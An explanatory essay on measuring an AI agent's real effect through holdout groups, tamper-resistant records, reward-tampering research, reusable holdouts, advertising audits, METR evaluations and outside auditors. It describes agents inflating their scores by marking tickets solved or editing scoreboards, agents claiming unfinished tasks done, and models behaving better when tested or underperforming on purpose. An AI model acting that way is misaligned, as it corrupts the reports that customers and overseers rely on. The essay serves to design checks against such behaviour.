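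In practice an ad system doesn't always know whether its ad will appear, because the website can reject it. Johnson and colleagues therefore built a version at Google that makes the prediction for both groups. The system runs a simulated auction for everyone, with the shoe ad included, and logs every case where that ad wins. Only then does it check which group the person is in and run the real auction. The estimate is

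**effect per person reached = (average outcome of logged people in the ad group − average outcome of logged people in the control group) ÷ share of logged people in the ad group who saw the ad**

An agent could use almost the same procedure. For each customer in both groups, it decides whether to contact them and logs the message it intends to send. A separate program, the gate, then looks up the customer's group and either sends the message or blocks it. The agent doesn't know which group the customer is in when it decides.

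In the example with 20,000 customers, suppose the agent logged 1,000 people in each group whom it intended to contact. Of these, 120 bought something in the agent's group and 80 in the holdout. The gap is still 40 sales, but the standard error falls from 31 to about 13, so chance is now an unlikely explanation. If 50 of the 1,000 messages never arrived, the company should still count all 1,000 people and divide the gap of four percentage points by 0.95, which gives an increase of 4.2 points among the customers reached. Dropping those 50 people from the agent's group alone would bring back a selection effect.

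Only the agent's first intended action is fully comparable between the two groups. After that, a customer who got the message may reply or visit the website, and the agent will respond to that. The matching customer in the holdout has no message to reply to. The company can count everything that customers in both groups buy after the first intended message, but it can't fairly compare customers who got five messages with holdout customers for whom the agent logged five.

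The blocked messages can also mislead an agent that learns from its results. When a customer doesn't respond to a message that was blocked, the agent may conclude that the message was bad or that such customers aren't worth contacting. The company should remove blocked cases from the data the agent learns from. It also has to ensure that the agent can reach customers only through the gate.

The same procedure could work for other jobs. A support agent could draft its first answer to every question, and the gate could then send a random share of the questions to staff instead. A coding agent could list the bugs it would take on, and a random selection of them could go to a developer. This avoids the usual problem that staff get the harder work, because the comparison includes only jobs the agent would have accepted.

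Johnson and colleagues tried their method on an online sports shop's remarketing ads, which reach the people most likely to buy anyway. The ads still raised purchases by about 11%. *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2017) later reported median increases of 17% in site visits and 8% in conversions across 432 experiments on Google's display network. A good holdout can therefore also show that an ad or agent deserves some of the credit it gets.

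### Switching the agent off by place or by day

A company can also switch the agent on in some randomly chosen places and off in others, as eBay did with search ads. This test needs only the total sales in each place, so it works even when nobody can tell which customers saw the ad or spoke to the agent. It also helps when customers influence one another, because most friends and neighbours will be in the same group. A bank could test a support agent by branch, and a software company could test a coding agent by team.

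The weakness is that there are far fewer branches than customers. People who use the same branch share its staff, its opening hours and the local economy, so their outcomes tend to be correlated. If that correlation is only 0.01, the formula that applied to panels of judges shows that 500 customers of one branch provide about as much information as 500 ÷ (1 + 499 × 0.01) ≈ 83 unrelated customers. A test with 40 such branches has 20,000 customers but provides only as much information as about 3,300 unrelated ones.

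Sometimes an agent affects everyone in a place at once. If a support agent answers the easy questions, the queue for human staff gets shorter, and customers in the holdout benefit too. The company can instead switch the agent on and off for everyone in different time periods. Wilbur, in *Advertising Measurement*, suggests randomizing ad budgets over time for advertisers who can't use a platform's own experiments. The company should pick the days at random, because a manager might switch the agent on on days they expect to be busy, and simple alternation can coincide with another pattern, such as weekly staff rotas.

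Effects that carry over from one day to the next are harder to deal with. Suppose a shop sells 100 items a day without its sales agent. On Monday the agent is on and persuades ten people to buy who would otherwise have bought on Tuesday. Monday's sales are 110. On Tuesday the agent is off and sales are 90. Comparing the two days shows a gain of 20 sales a day, but the true gain is zero. Longer periods reduce this error, and the company can leave out the first day or two after each switch, but then it has fewer periods to compare.

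### A small permanent holdout

An experiment's results may not hold once conditions change. Wilbur notes that eBay, whose experiment had found its ads a waste of money, reasonably began advertising again after it lost its place among the free search results. Results for an agent can go out of date faster, because the supplier may change the underlying model several times a year and the agent may keep learning in between.

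BCG recommends keeping a "global holdout", a random group of customers who receive no actions from the agent. A company can then check every month whether the customers its agent acts on are still doing better than the holdout group. In the earlier example of a shop that divided its agent's sales by 6.5, a permanent holdout would have shown the agent's real effect shrinking as it learned to choose likely buyers.

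A holdout also helps with two errors that develop over time. Customers may respond to a new kind of message because it is new, and BCG suggests waiting 8 to 12 weeks for this to wear off. Later, people who find the agent annoying leave, so the remaining customers are the ones who like it. The company will notice this loss if it set up the holdout at the start and still counts the people who left either group.

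A small holdout limits the precision of the whole test. Groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people are about as informative as two equal groups of

**2 × *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ (*n*₁ + *n*₂)**

If a company with 100,000 customers holds out 2% of them, comparing the groups of 98,000 and 2,000 measures the agent's effect about as precisely as comparing two groups of 3,920 each. Doubling the holdout to 4% raises that to 7,680 each. But BCG points out that managers with quarterly sales targets will want a smaller holdout.

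Other departments can unknowingly spoil the holdout. For example, a branch employee may call customers whom the agent was supposed to leave alone, which makes the agent's effect look smaller. A permanent holdout also measures only the total effect of the agent's actions, so the company needs smaller experiments within the agent's group to find out which actions help.

BCG expects agents to design those experiments themselves, since no analyst could plan a test for each of thousands of combinations. An agent could reasonably propose what to test, but if it also decides which customers go into each group, it can make an action look more effective by assigning the likeliest buyers to it. The company can avoid this by letting the agent set the proportions, such as 70% to one message and 30% to another, while a separate program randomly assigns the customers and records the probabilities used.

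### How many customers does a test need?

To find the number of people a test needs, a company has to decide how small an effect it wants to detect and how often it is willing to be wrong. For two equal groups,

***n* per group = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)²*σ*² ÷ *δ*²**

Here *δ* is the smallest effect worth detecting and *σ* is the standard deviation of the outcome across people. The usual choices are *z*₁ = 1.96, which gives an agent with no effect a 5% chance of appearing to have one, and *z*₂ = 0.84, which gives an 80% chance (the power) of detecting an effect of size *δ*. With these values, 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² is about 15.7.

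Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 large ad experiments, and their typical retailer supplied the figures in the earlier example of a campaign that raises sales by 35 cents a person. The standard deviation is $75, so the retailer needs

**15.7 × 75² ÷ 0.35² ≈ 720,000 people per group**

That is enough to show that the ads had an effect, but the retailer probably wants to know whether they made money. The campaign costs 14 cents a person, so at a 50% margin it breaks even if it raises sales by 28 cents a person. To distinguish 35 cents from 28, the test needs a *δ* of 7 cents, a fifth of the earlier value. That requires 5², or 25, times as many people, about 18 million per group.

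Most advertisers never come close to measuring their returns precisely. In an early draft of their study, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2013) calculated that only three of the 25 experiments could reliably tell a campaign with a 50% return from one that broke even. In the final paper, the median confidence interval for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide.

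Running a small experiment anyway can mislead the retailer. With 100,000 people per group, the standard error in this example is about 34 cents. Even with the lenient one-sided test that Lewis and Rao use, the result would be significant only if the measured effect exceeded 55 cents, while the true effect is 35 cents. Campaigns with significant results would therefore, on average, look much more effective than they were.

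For agents, many outcomes are simply yes or no. If a share *p*₁ of cases succeed without the agent and *p*₂ with it, the formula becomes

***n* per group = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²**

Suppose a company resolves 60% of its support cases within a week, and it wants to know whether a new agent raises this to 64%. Then

**7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2304) ÷ 0.04² ≈ 2,300 cases per group**

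A company with 200 cases a day could finish in a little over three weeks, plus a week for the last cases. To detect an increase from 60% to 61%, it would need about 37,500 cases per group and more than a year. If only half of the cases assigned to the agent reach it, the four-point effect shrinks to two points across the whole group. The company would then need about 9,300 cases per group.

Data on customers' past behaviour can make a holdout test more precise without adding people. Lewis and Rao used each customer's past purchases to explain some of the variation in sales. If past behaviour explains half of the variation, the test needs half as many people for the same precision. This adjustment is safe when the data come from before the test, because the agent can't have affected them.

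Wilbur recommends a trial run in which both groups get the same treatment. If they differ by more than chance allows, something is wrong with the assignment or the records. The trial also shows how small an effect the test can detect. Wilbur also recommends deciding in advance how the company will act on each possible result. An estimate that every dollar of advertising brings in $1.50 of extra sales is useful if the plausible range is $1.45 to $1.55, but it means very little if the range runs from a loss of $1.10 to a gain of $4.10.

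### Predicting the effect from past experiments

A company with hundreds of campaigns can't run a large experiment on each. In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2026) propose running experiments on some campaigns and using the results to predict the effect of the rest.

Researchers trained a model on 2,226 results from 998 experiments at Meta, most of which measured several outcomes. The model learned to predict the extra conversions per dollar that the experiments had measured. Its inputs were each campaign's settings and figures that any campaign produces, such as how many people saw the ad, how many people in the target audience bought something, and how many sales last-click attribution credited to the campaign. For a new campaign, the model needs only these inputs.

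They scored the predictions by

***R*² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions ÷ squared errors from always guessing the average)**

giving more weight to expensive campaigns. A perfect prediction scores 1 and always guessing the average scores 0. On campaigns the model had not seen, it scored 0.88. Last-click attribution, taken at face value, scored 0.19.

Last-click was nevertheless the most useful input. It put the campaigns in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.89, but overstated the effect by a different amount in each industry. It counted about 1.2 times as many conversions as the ads caused in online retail, and about twice as many in travel. The model could learn these differences from the experiments, whereas the methods that failed in the earlier Facebook studies had to estimate the effect without any.

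The improvement in decisions is smaller. Gordon and colleagues imagine an advertiser who keeps a campaign only if its extra conversions per dollar are above the median for its kind. When the outcome was a purchase or something similar, last-click led to the wrong decision for about 19% of campaigns and the model for about 12%. Most of the last-click errors were decisions to keep campaigns that should have been dropped.

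The score also depends on how closely a new campaign resembles the old ones:

| Test of the model | *R*² |
|---|---|
| Trained on 50 results | 0.37 |
| Trained on 400 results | 0.72 |
| Trained on 1,600 results | 0.81 |
| New campaigns from known advertisers | 0.87 |
| Campaigns from advertisers it had never seen | 0.72 |
| 2020 campaigns, trained only on 2019 | 0.60 |

The last row is worrying for anyone who wants to do this with agents. All the experiments began between November 2019 and March 2020, so the "years" were only months apart. A model trained on an equally small sample from 2020 scored 0.81. Gordon and colleagues also warn against assuming that last-click would be as informative for search ads, where the person clicking has often already decided to buy.

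Nobody seems to have published a comparable collection of experiments on agents. To build one, a supplier of support agents would need several hundred randomized tests across different clients, all using the same definition of a solved problem. The easily collected figures might include billed resolutions, handovers to staff, and customers who came back within a week. The collection would have to include tests with disappointing results, or the model would predict that agents always help. It would also need new tests after every major change to the agent. Gordon and colleagues suggest that ad platforms run small experiments continuously in the background for this purpose.

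If the company pays the agent's supplier according to the predicted effect, Goodhart's law applies to the predictions as well. The company would have to keep some customers in a holdout to check them.

### Objections to withholding the agent

A holdout saves money as well as losing it, although cost is the usual objection. If the campaign works, the retailer in the example gives up 17.5 cents of profit for each person it holds out and saves the 14 cents it would have spent on ads, so holding out 720,000 people costs about $25,000. If the ads do nothing, the holdout saves about $100,000. In the support test, holding out 2,300 cases leaves about 92 more unresolved. Staff can deal with these for $8 each, so the holdout costs $736, minus whatever the agent would have charged.

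Before the test, nobody knows whether the agent helps customers, and those in the holdout keep the service they already had, so holding them out is less unfair than it may seem. A company that plans to give the agent to everybody can introduce it in a random order, so that customers who are still waiting act as the holdout. It can also compare a lot of the agent's help with a little, much as Wilbur suggests comparing 150% of an ad budget with 50%, but that shows only the value of the extra help, not of the agent as a whole. Some cases, such as a customer reporting fraud, shouldn't be left to chance. The company should remove these before it assigns the groups, and the result won't apply to them.

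Spillover between groups can make the estimate too low or too high. If an agent shortens a queue that the holdout shares, the holdout benefits too and the agent looks less useful. The same happens when a coding agent fixes shared software, because the fix also helps teams working without the agent. But if a sales agent sells the last seats on a flight, customers in the holdout can't buy them, so the difference between the groups exaggerates the gain. Assigning whole branches, teams or flights to each group reduces the problem but makes the estimate less precise.

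Some outcomes take a long time to measure. A customer who buys today might otherwise have bought next month, and a bug may not appear until winter. The company can keep the groups separate and continue counting, but it may be using a different agent by the time it has an answer. It could instead make a provisional decision using an early measure, such as whether customers contact the company again within a week, and keep a small holdout to check that decision later. The company can trust the early measure more if early and late results have agreed in several past tests.

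People can also refuse to join the control group, as many of METR's developers did. Asking for less sometimes helps. A developer who won't give up AI for a month may give it up for one job in ten, as long as the job is picked at random after the developer has listed all of them. A company can also compare the new agent with last year's, which fewer people will object to using, but this measures only the improvement over the old agent.

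If people insist on choosing for themselves whether to use the agent, the company can randomize encouragement instead, for example by offering training in the agent to a random half of the staff. Suppose 80% of the trained half then use the agent, compared with 50% of the others, and the trained half finish six more jobs per 100 people each week. The training led an extra 30 people in every 100 to use the agent, so the agent added about 6 ÷ 0.30 = 20 jobs each week per 100 people who used it because of the training. This calculation assumes that the training had no other effect on their work. It also doesn't measure the agent's effect on people who would have used it anyway, or the effect it would have had on people who still refused it.

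## Who should keep the record of outcomes and check the score?

A holdout shows what an agent added only if somebody counts the outcomes correctly in both groups. A support agent that can mark its own tickets as "solved" can score higher than the holdout group even if it hasn't solved any customer's problem.

### Records the agent can't change

Some database entries are the outcome, and others only describe it. When an airline's agent moves a passenger to a later flight in the reservation system, the passenger has a seat on that flight. The agent needs permission to make that change, and a separate program with read-only access can check the reservation against what the passenger asked for. But when a support agent marks a ticket "solved", the customer's router may still be broken, so nobody should score the agent by a field that it fills in itself.

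| Job | The agent's own entry | A better record | A later check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling | "Sale" in its log | Payment reaching the company's bank | Refunds within 60 days |
| Customer support | "Solved" in the ticket | A test of the connection | Another contact on any channel within a week |
| Programming | "Done" in its closing message | Tests the agent can't read or edit | Code that developers revert within a month |

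The company should also write down what counts as success before the agent starts. If it decides after reading the agent's report, a persuasive report can change the standard. A condition fixed in advance and hidden from the agent showed that browser agents had not finished simple web tasks they claimed to have finished.

A hidden test may unfairly require something the developer never asked for, and an honest agent will then fail it. Somebody has to read a sample of the failures to find and correct such tests, and the agent shouldn't see the corrected versions either.

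Waiting for refunds before comparing two agents can change which one looks better. Suppose a new sales agent reports 1,000 sales in March. The bank shows 980 payments for the new agent and 900 for the old one. By the end of May, 110 of the new agent's customers have asked for refunds, but only 20 of the old one's. That leaves 870 sales for the new agent and 880 for the old. The company also has to deduct refunds from the holdout's purchases, or the comparison will be biased against the agent. And if the same agent handles refunds, it can improve its record by making refunds hard to get.

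### Rating an action the agent did not take

Preventing an agent from changing its own score is harder during training, when the agent learns from that score. Normally, the agent acts, a person or program rates the action, and training makes highly rated actions more likely. If the agent gives itself a high rating by editing the score, training makes such edits more likely. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato et al., 2020) proposes a method for training agents that can interfere with their own feedback.

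With decoupled approval, the agent makes two separate random draws from the actions it might take. It carries out one and gets a rating for the other, and training changes the probability of only the rated action. Editing the scoreboard still corrupts ratings, but those ratings apply to whichever action came up in the other draw.

For example, honest work might deserve a rating of 8 and editing the scoreboard a rating of 2, but an edit makes the scoreboard show 10 for any action. If the agent currently chooses each of them half the time, the average ratings are:

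| | Rated on the action it takes | Rated on a separately drawn action |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 8 | ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9 |
| Editing the scoreboard | 10 | ½ × 2 + ½ × 10 = 6 |

Under the usual method the agent learns to edit the scoreboard. Under decoupled approval it learns to do honest work, because an edit raises the ratings of both actions. If *p* is the chance that the agent carries out an edit, then

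**advantage of honest work = (8 − 2) × (1 − *p*)**

This is positive unless the agent always edits, but it shrinks as edits become more common. The method therefore works best if training starts before the agent has learned to tamper.

It can also fail if the edit is more selective. If the edited scoreboard shows 10 for edits and 0 for honest work, honest work averages 4 and editing averages 6, so the agent still learns to edit.

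Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world against otherwise equivalent agents that were always rated on the action they were taking. They also tried the more obvious remedy of training a neural network to detect tampering and subtracting a penalty whenever the network detected any.

The rater has to judge an action that nobody carried out, so there is no sale or refund to check. The rating is a prediction, and it can be wrong, just as the model judge was wrong when it approved a sensible-looking page header that then lost sign-ups. Decoupled approval removes the reward for corrupting a rating, but it can't correct the rater's mistakes.

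### How a holdout wears out

A test can also become less reliable when an agent takes it many times, even if the agent has no access to it. This problem affects both machine learning holdouts, which are test cases kept back from the system, and holdout groups of customers from whom the company withholds the agent.

Suppose an agent has to guess whether each of 1,000 past customers renewed a subscription, and half of them did. It tries 1,000 strategies, all of them worthless, and gets a score for each one on the same 1,000 customers. Each strategy is right about 50% of the time, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. On average, the best of 1,000 such scores is 3.24 standard errors above the middle:

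**50% + 3.24 × √(0.25 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 55.1%**

If somebody had picked that strategy in advance, chance would produce such a good score only about once in 1,700 tests. But the strategy was picked because it scored best, so the company should expect a score that good by chance. On new customers, the strategy will be right about half the time.

An agent can do far better by using the scores more cleverly. It can reverse every strategy that scored below 50%, so that they all score slightly above, and then let all 1,000 vote on each customer. The strategies now beat 50% by an average of about 1.3 points on these customers, and these small advantages add up to make the vote right for about 79% of them. The vote is still no better than a coin flip for anybody else. To do this, the agent needs only the 1,000 overall scores, not any individual customer's answer.

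*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) proposes a remedy called the reusable holdout. Its main algorithm, Thresholdout, uses a training set that the agent can examine freely and a holdout set that it can't. When the agent submits a strategy, Thresholdout scores it on both sets and compares the scores, adding random noise to the comparison. If the scores are close, it returns the training score, which the agent could have worked out for itself. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout score, also with noise added.

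Suppose each set has 1,000 customers and the threshold is eight points. A worthless strategy's two scores typically differ by about two points, so the program almost always returns the training score. The agent can still combine its strategies into a vote that is right for 79% of the training set. But that vote scores about 50% on the holdout set, and when the agent submits it, the program returns a figure close to 50%.

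Each time the program reveals a holdout score, it uses up part of a fixed budget, and when the budget runs out it stops answering. The threshold also hides small differences, so in this example the program can't reliably reveal that a strategy is five points worse on the holdout than on the training set.

The mathematical guarantees are weaker than the idea suggests. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) gives a bound on Thresholdout's error. If *T* is the threshold and *β* is the accepted chance of a larger error, the bound can never be tighter than

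***T* ÷ √*β***

With a threshold of eight points and 95% confidence, the worst-case bound on the error is 0.08 ÷ √0.05, or about 36 points, which is nearly useless. Guaranteeing an error below five points would require a threshold of about one point, and each set would then need more than 50,000 customers to keep chance differences below that threshold as reliably as before. Actual errors are usually much smaller than the worst-case bound.

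More generally, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) shows that when someone can choose each question after seeing the earlier answers, the data its method needs grow with the square root of the number of questions. An agent that asks four times as many questions therefore needs a holdout about twice as large. The paper also shows that no practical method for arbitrary questions can do much better.

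Another approach is to give the agent less information. In *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the program reports only whether a strategy passed. If the agent stops at its first pass, every earlier result is a failure, so it learns almost nothing that could help it choose the next strategy. For 1,000 worthless strategies and 1,000 customers, a pass mark of about 56.2% keeps the chance of any false pass below 5%. However, a strategy with a true success rate of 55% will usually fail.

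The simplest remedy is new data. The agent can tune on old cases without limit, and the company then scores the final version once, on cases that arrived afterwards. A worthless strategy that looked five points better than chance on the old cases would average 50% on the new ones. A company with 200 support cases a day collects 1,000 new ones in five days, so it has little need for Thresholdout. The more elaborate methods are worth considering when each case takes a lot of work, such as a programming task that takes a person a week.

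If an agent has tried hundreds of kinds of message and kept the one that did best compared with the holdout group, the company should collect new data before believing the result. It can do this by dividing customers at random again and testing that message on the new groups.

### How advertising audits its own measurements

These precautions work when the company runs the test itself. Advertisers often can't, because the platform holds the records, so the industry has set up organizations to check those records.

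The Media Rating Council (MRC), an American industry body, accredits companies that measure audiences and ads. It dates from the 1960s, when Congress held hearings on the accuracy of broadcast ratings. According to IAB and MRC's *Attention Measurement Guidelines* (2025), a company seeking accreditation must disclose its methods, meet minimum standards and submit to audits that the MRC designs. In 2022 the MRC published standards for measuring outcomes such as sales, including requirements for the quality of the data used.

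An audit like this should catch an error such as Facebook dividing viewing time by the wrong number of people. It is less useful against overattribution, because a company can disclose that it uses last-click attribution, apply the rule correctly and still pass.

In *The Anatomy of Outcomes in Video Advertising* (2025), the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade group, defines an outcome as an action by a consumer "that is influenced by ad exposure". By that definition, nobody can count outcomes without first knowing what the ad caused. The IAB lists inconsistent attribution methods and limited access to data among the reasons measurements vary so widely.

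Advertisers also pay verification companies to check that ads appeared where people could see them and that the viewers were not bots. These companies make mistakes too. In 2025 the research firm Adalytics reported that tools from several leading verification companies had let through ad views by obvious bots, though the companies disputed its conclusions.

A verification company may also depend on the platform it is checking. In Digiday's *The IAB is developing a framework to tackle AI advertising measurement*, Michael Bishop, a co-founder of the advertising platform OpenAds, says that Facebook wrote the code that connected outside companies to its data. The companies didn't run their own tracking code on Facebook, he says, but tested Facebook's code by hand and "rubber stamped" the result. Bishop's company sells AI advertising and has a commercial reason to criticize the established platforms.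 But if his account is right, advertisers who paid for an outside check were still relying on Facebook's own data and code.

### Who gets credit when an assistant recommends the shoes?

AI assistants have made the problem of access worse. Suppose the woman who wanted running shoes asks an assistant which ones to buy, and it recommends a shop. She types the shop's name into a search engine and clicks the ad at the top. The shop's records credit the sale to the search ad, and only the company that runs the assistant has a record of the recommendation.

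On November 12, 2026, the IAB published its AI-Era Attribution Blueprint. Its three labels for a sale are "Human-Owned", "AI-Assisted" and "AI-Executed". As Rijo (2026) explains in *AI-shaped sales often get credited to search and direct, IAB warns*, the right label depends on how much of the work AI did in creating the interest, choosing the product and completing the purchase. The IAB sets out who may claim a part in a sale and what evidence they need, but it doesn't assign percentages of credit. Jarboe (2026) sums up this principle as "a claim is not credit" in *Paid Search Has An AI Blind Spot*.

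That is better than dividing $100 among whichever ads left a record, and it gives the shop something specific to ask for. One of the IAB's sample questions is what data an advertiser should request when a platform says AI produced 20% of its sales.

Checking the score often requires data that the platform won't provide. Rijo reports that the IAB concedes much of the evidence is inside AI platforms that don't yet disclose it. Caroline Giegerich, who led the work, told Digiday before publication that some of it doesn't exist. She answered "everything" when asked what the working group had found hardest to agree on.

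Even a complete log would only show that the assistant recommended the shop, not whether the recommendation caused a visit. *IAB blueprint highlights gaps in measuring AI's sales impact* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that people who get a brand recommendation from an assistant are 2.5 times more likely to visit the brand's website within a week, but that only 8.8% of those visits count as referrals from AI. Ordinary records therefore seem to miss most of the assistant's role. However, some of the difference in visits is probably a selection effect, because someone who asks about running shoes is more likely than most people to be shopping for them.

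Finding out how much would require the assistant to leave the shop out of a random share of the answers that would otherwise recommend it. Only the company that runs the assistant can do that, and it may also sell ads. Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* notes that OpenAI has been expanding its ads in ChatGPT across Europe, and warns that independent measurement could end up depending on data from the companies that sell the ads.

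### Outside tests of AI models

AI has no long-established equivalent of the MRC, but outside organizations such as METR test AI companies' models. METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

METR has found this harder to measure as models improve. In February, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even its expanded set of tasks as "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could do almost all of them. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published in November by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

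One reason is that METR has to know how long the tasks take people. Suppose three people try each of 100 tasks at $100 an hour. If each task takes an hour, this costs $30,000. If each takes a 40-hour working week, it costs $1.2 million, and a better model may be out by the time the results are in. METR has now added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

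It has also added work that no program can grade. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. So a company shouldn't assume that an agent excellent at programming can also design tests for its own work.

METR reports that AI systems typically know when someone is testing them, and can and do behave better as a result. It has been improving its automated monitors for cheating and deliberate underperformance.

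Outsiders have checked METR's own measure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that took people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for the models. A rise in the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

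ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined errors in the human times. The time horizon's doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, and counting people who tried a task and failed raised them by 28% to 47%. METR may also have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the results. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and has asked METR for the data.

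### The auditors due by December 31

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the six companies that signed a White House accord on AI in September 2026, have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they will also form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by then. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the audits themselves.

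The companies and the White House have described the auditors' job as assessing safety controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that developers are to monitor risks, set up controls, and bring in outsiders to judge whether the controls work. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, mentions monitoring a model's capabilities and alignment, and preventing models from hacking into systems. Neither account mentions claims about performance, such as how many support cases an agent solves or how much time it saves. A company that buys an agent in 2027 shouldn't treat the auditor's report as evidence for the performance claims in the sales brochure.

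The two subjects overlap. A developer's claim that its monitor catches 95% of dangerous actions is also a company's report on its own success. An auditor will need to know what the monitor missed and who decided what counted as dangerous.

Another kind of audit comes closer to what buyers need. Desai describes a joint offering from the accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC that combines a conventional audit of a supplier's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Quarterly tests are better than a single certificate, but a supplier could change the underlying model the day after a test.

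### How independent is the checker?

The accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then audits them. A developer could also agree with the auditor on a narrow scope, and customers might assume a favorable report covers the whole system.

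There is good evidence that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor, though the evidence comes from factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers assigned auditors to a random group of factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they inspected then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payments alone.

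A government body isn't automatically independent either. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI standards center, an independent division, to report informally to a White House office.

Moving the record to the customer only reverses the conflict of interest, because a customer that pays per solved case gains by counting too few. The manager who bought the agent may instead want a high count, since a poor result would make the purchase look like a mistake. It is safer for the customer's finance department to keep the record, for the supplier to have a copy, and for an outsider to settle disputes by checking a random sample.

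How the company uses that sample affects the supplier's incentives. Suppose a support agent claims 10,000 resolutions at $0.99 each, the company checks a random 200, and 20 turn out to be false. If the company withholds payment for only those 20, it saves $19.80, and the supplier still collects payment for about 980 other false claims. If the company applies the 10% error rate to the whole bill, it saves $990. The true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 14%, so the contract should say in advance which rate applies.

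Even a fairly paid checker needs data, some of which may be confidential. In its study of Anthropic, METR let the company redact non-public information but kept the right to disclose that information had been redacted and to say whether any findings depended heavily on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can't check the redacted evidence, but they know how much of the conclusion they are taking on trust, which advertisers usually don't know when they look at a platform's dashboard.

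An honest, well-informed checker can still make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose ten of an agent's 100 claims of success are false. A model judge whose mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, and who misses a fifth of the false claims, would miss two. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, one strong model repeated another's error roughly 60% of the time, and a judge that missed false claims at that rate would miss six. A program that reads the reservation database could find all ten.

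None of these checkers can tell how many of the 90 true successes the agent caused. To find out, an auditor would need the list of customers in the holdout, the program that assigned them, and the outcomes for both groups.

An agent might also recognize a scheduled audit and behave better during it. The company can avoid this by waiting until the agent has finished its ordinary work and then checking a random sample of cases.
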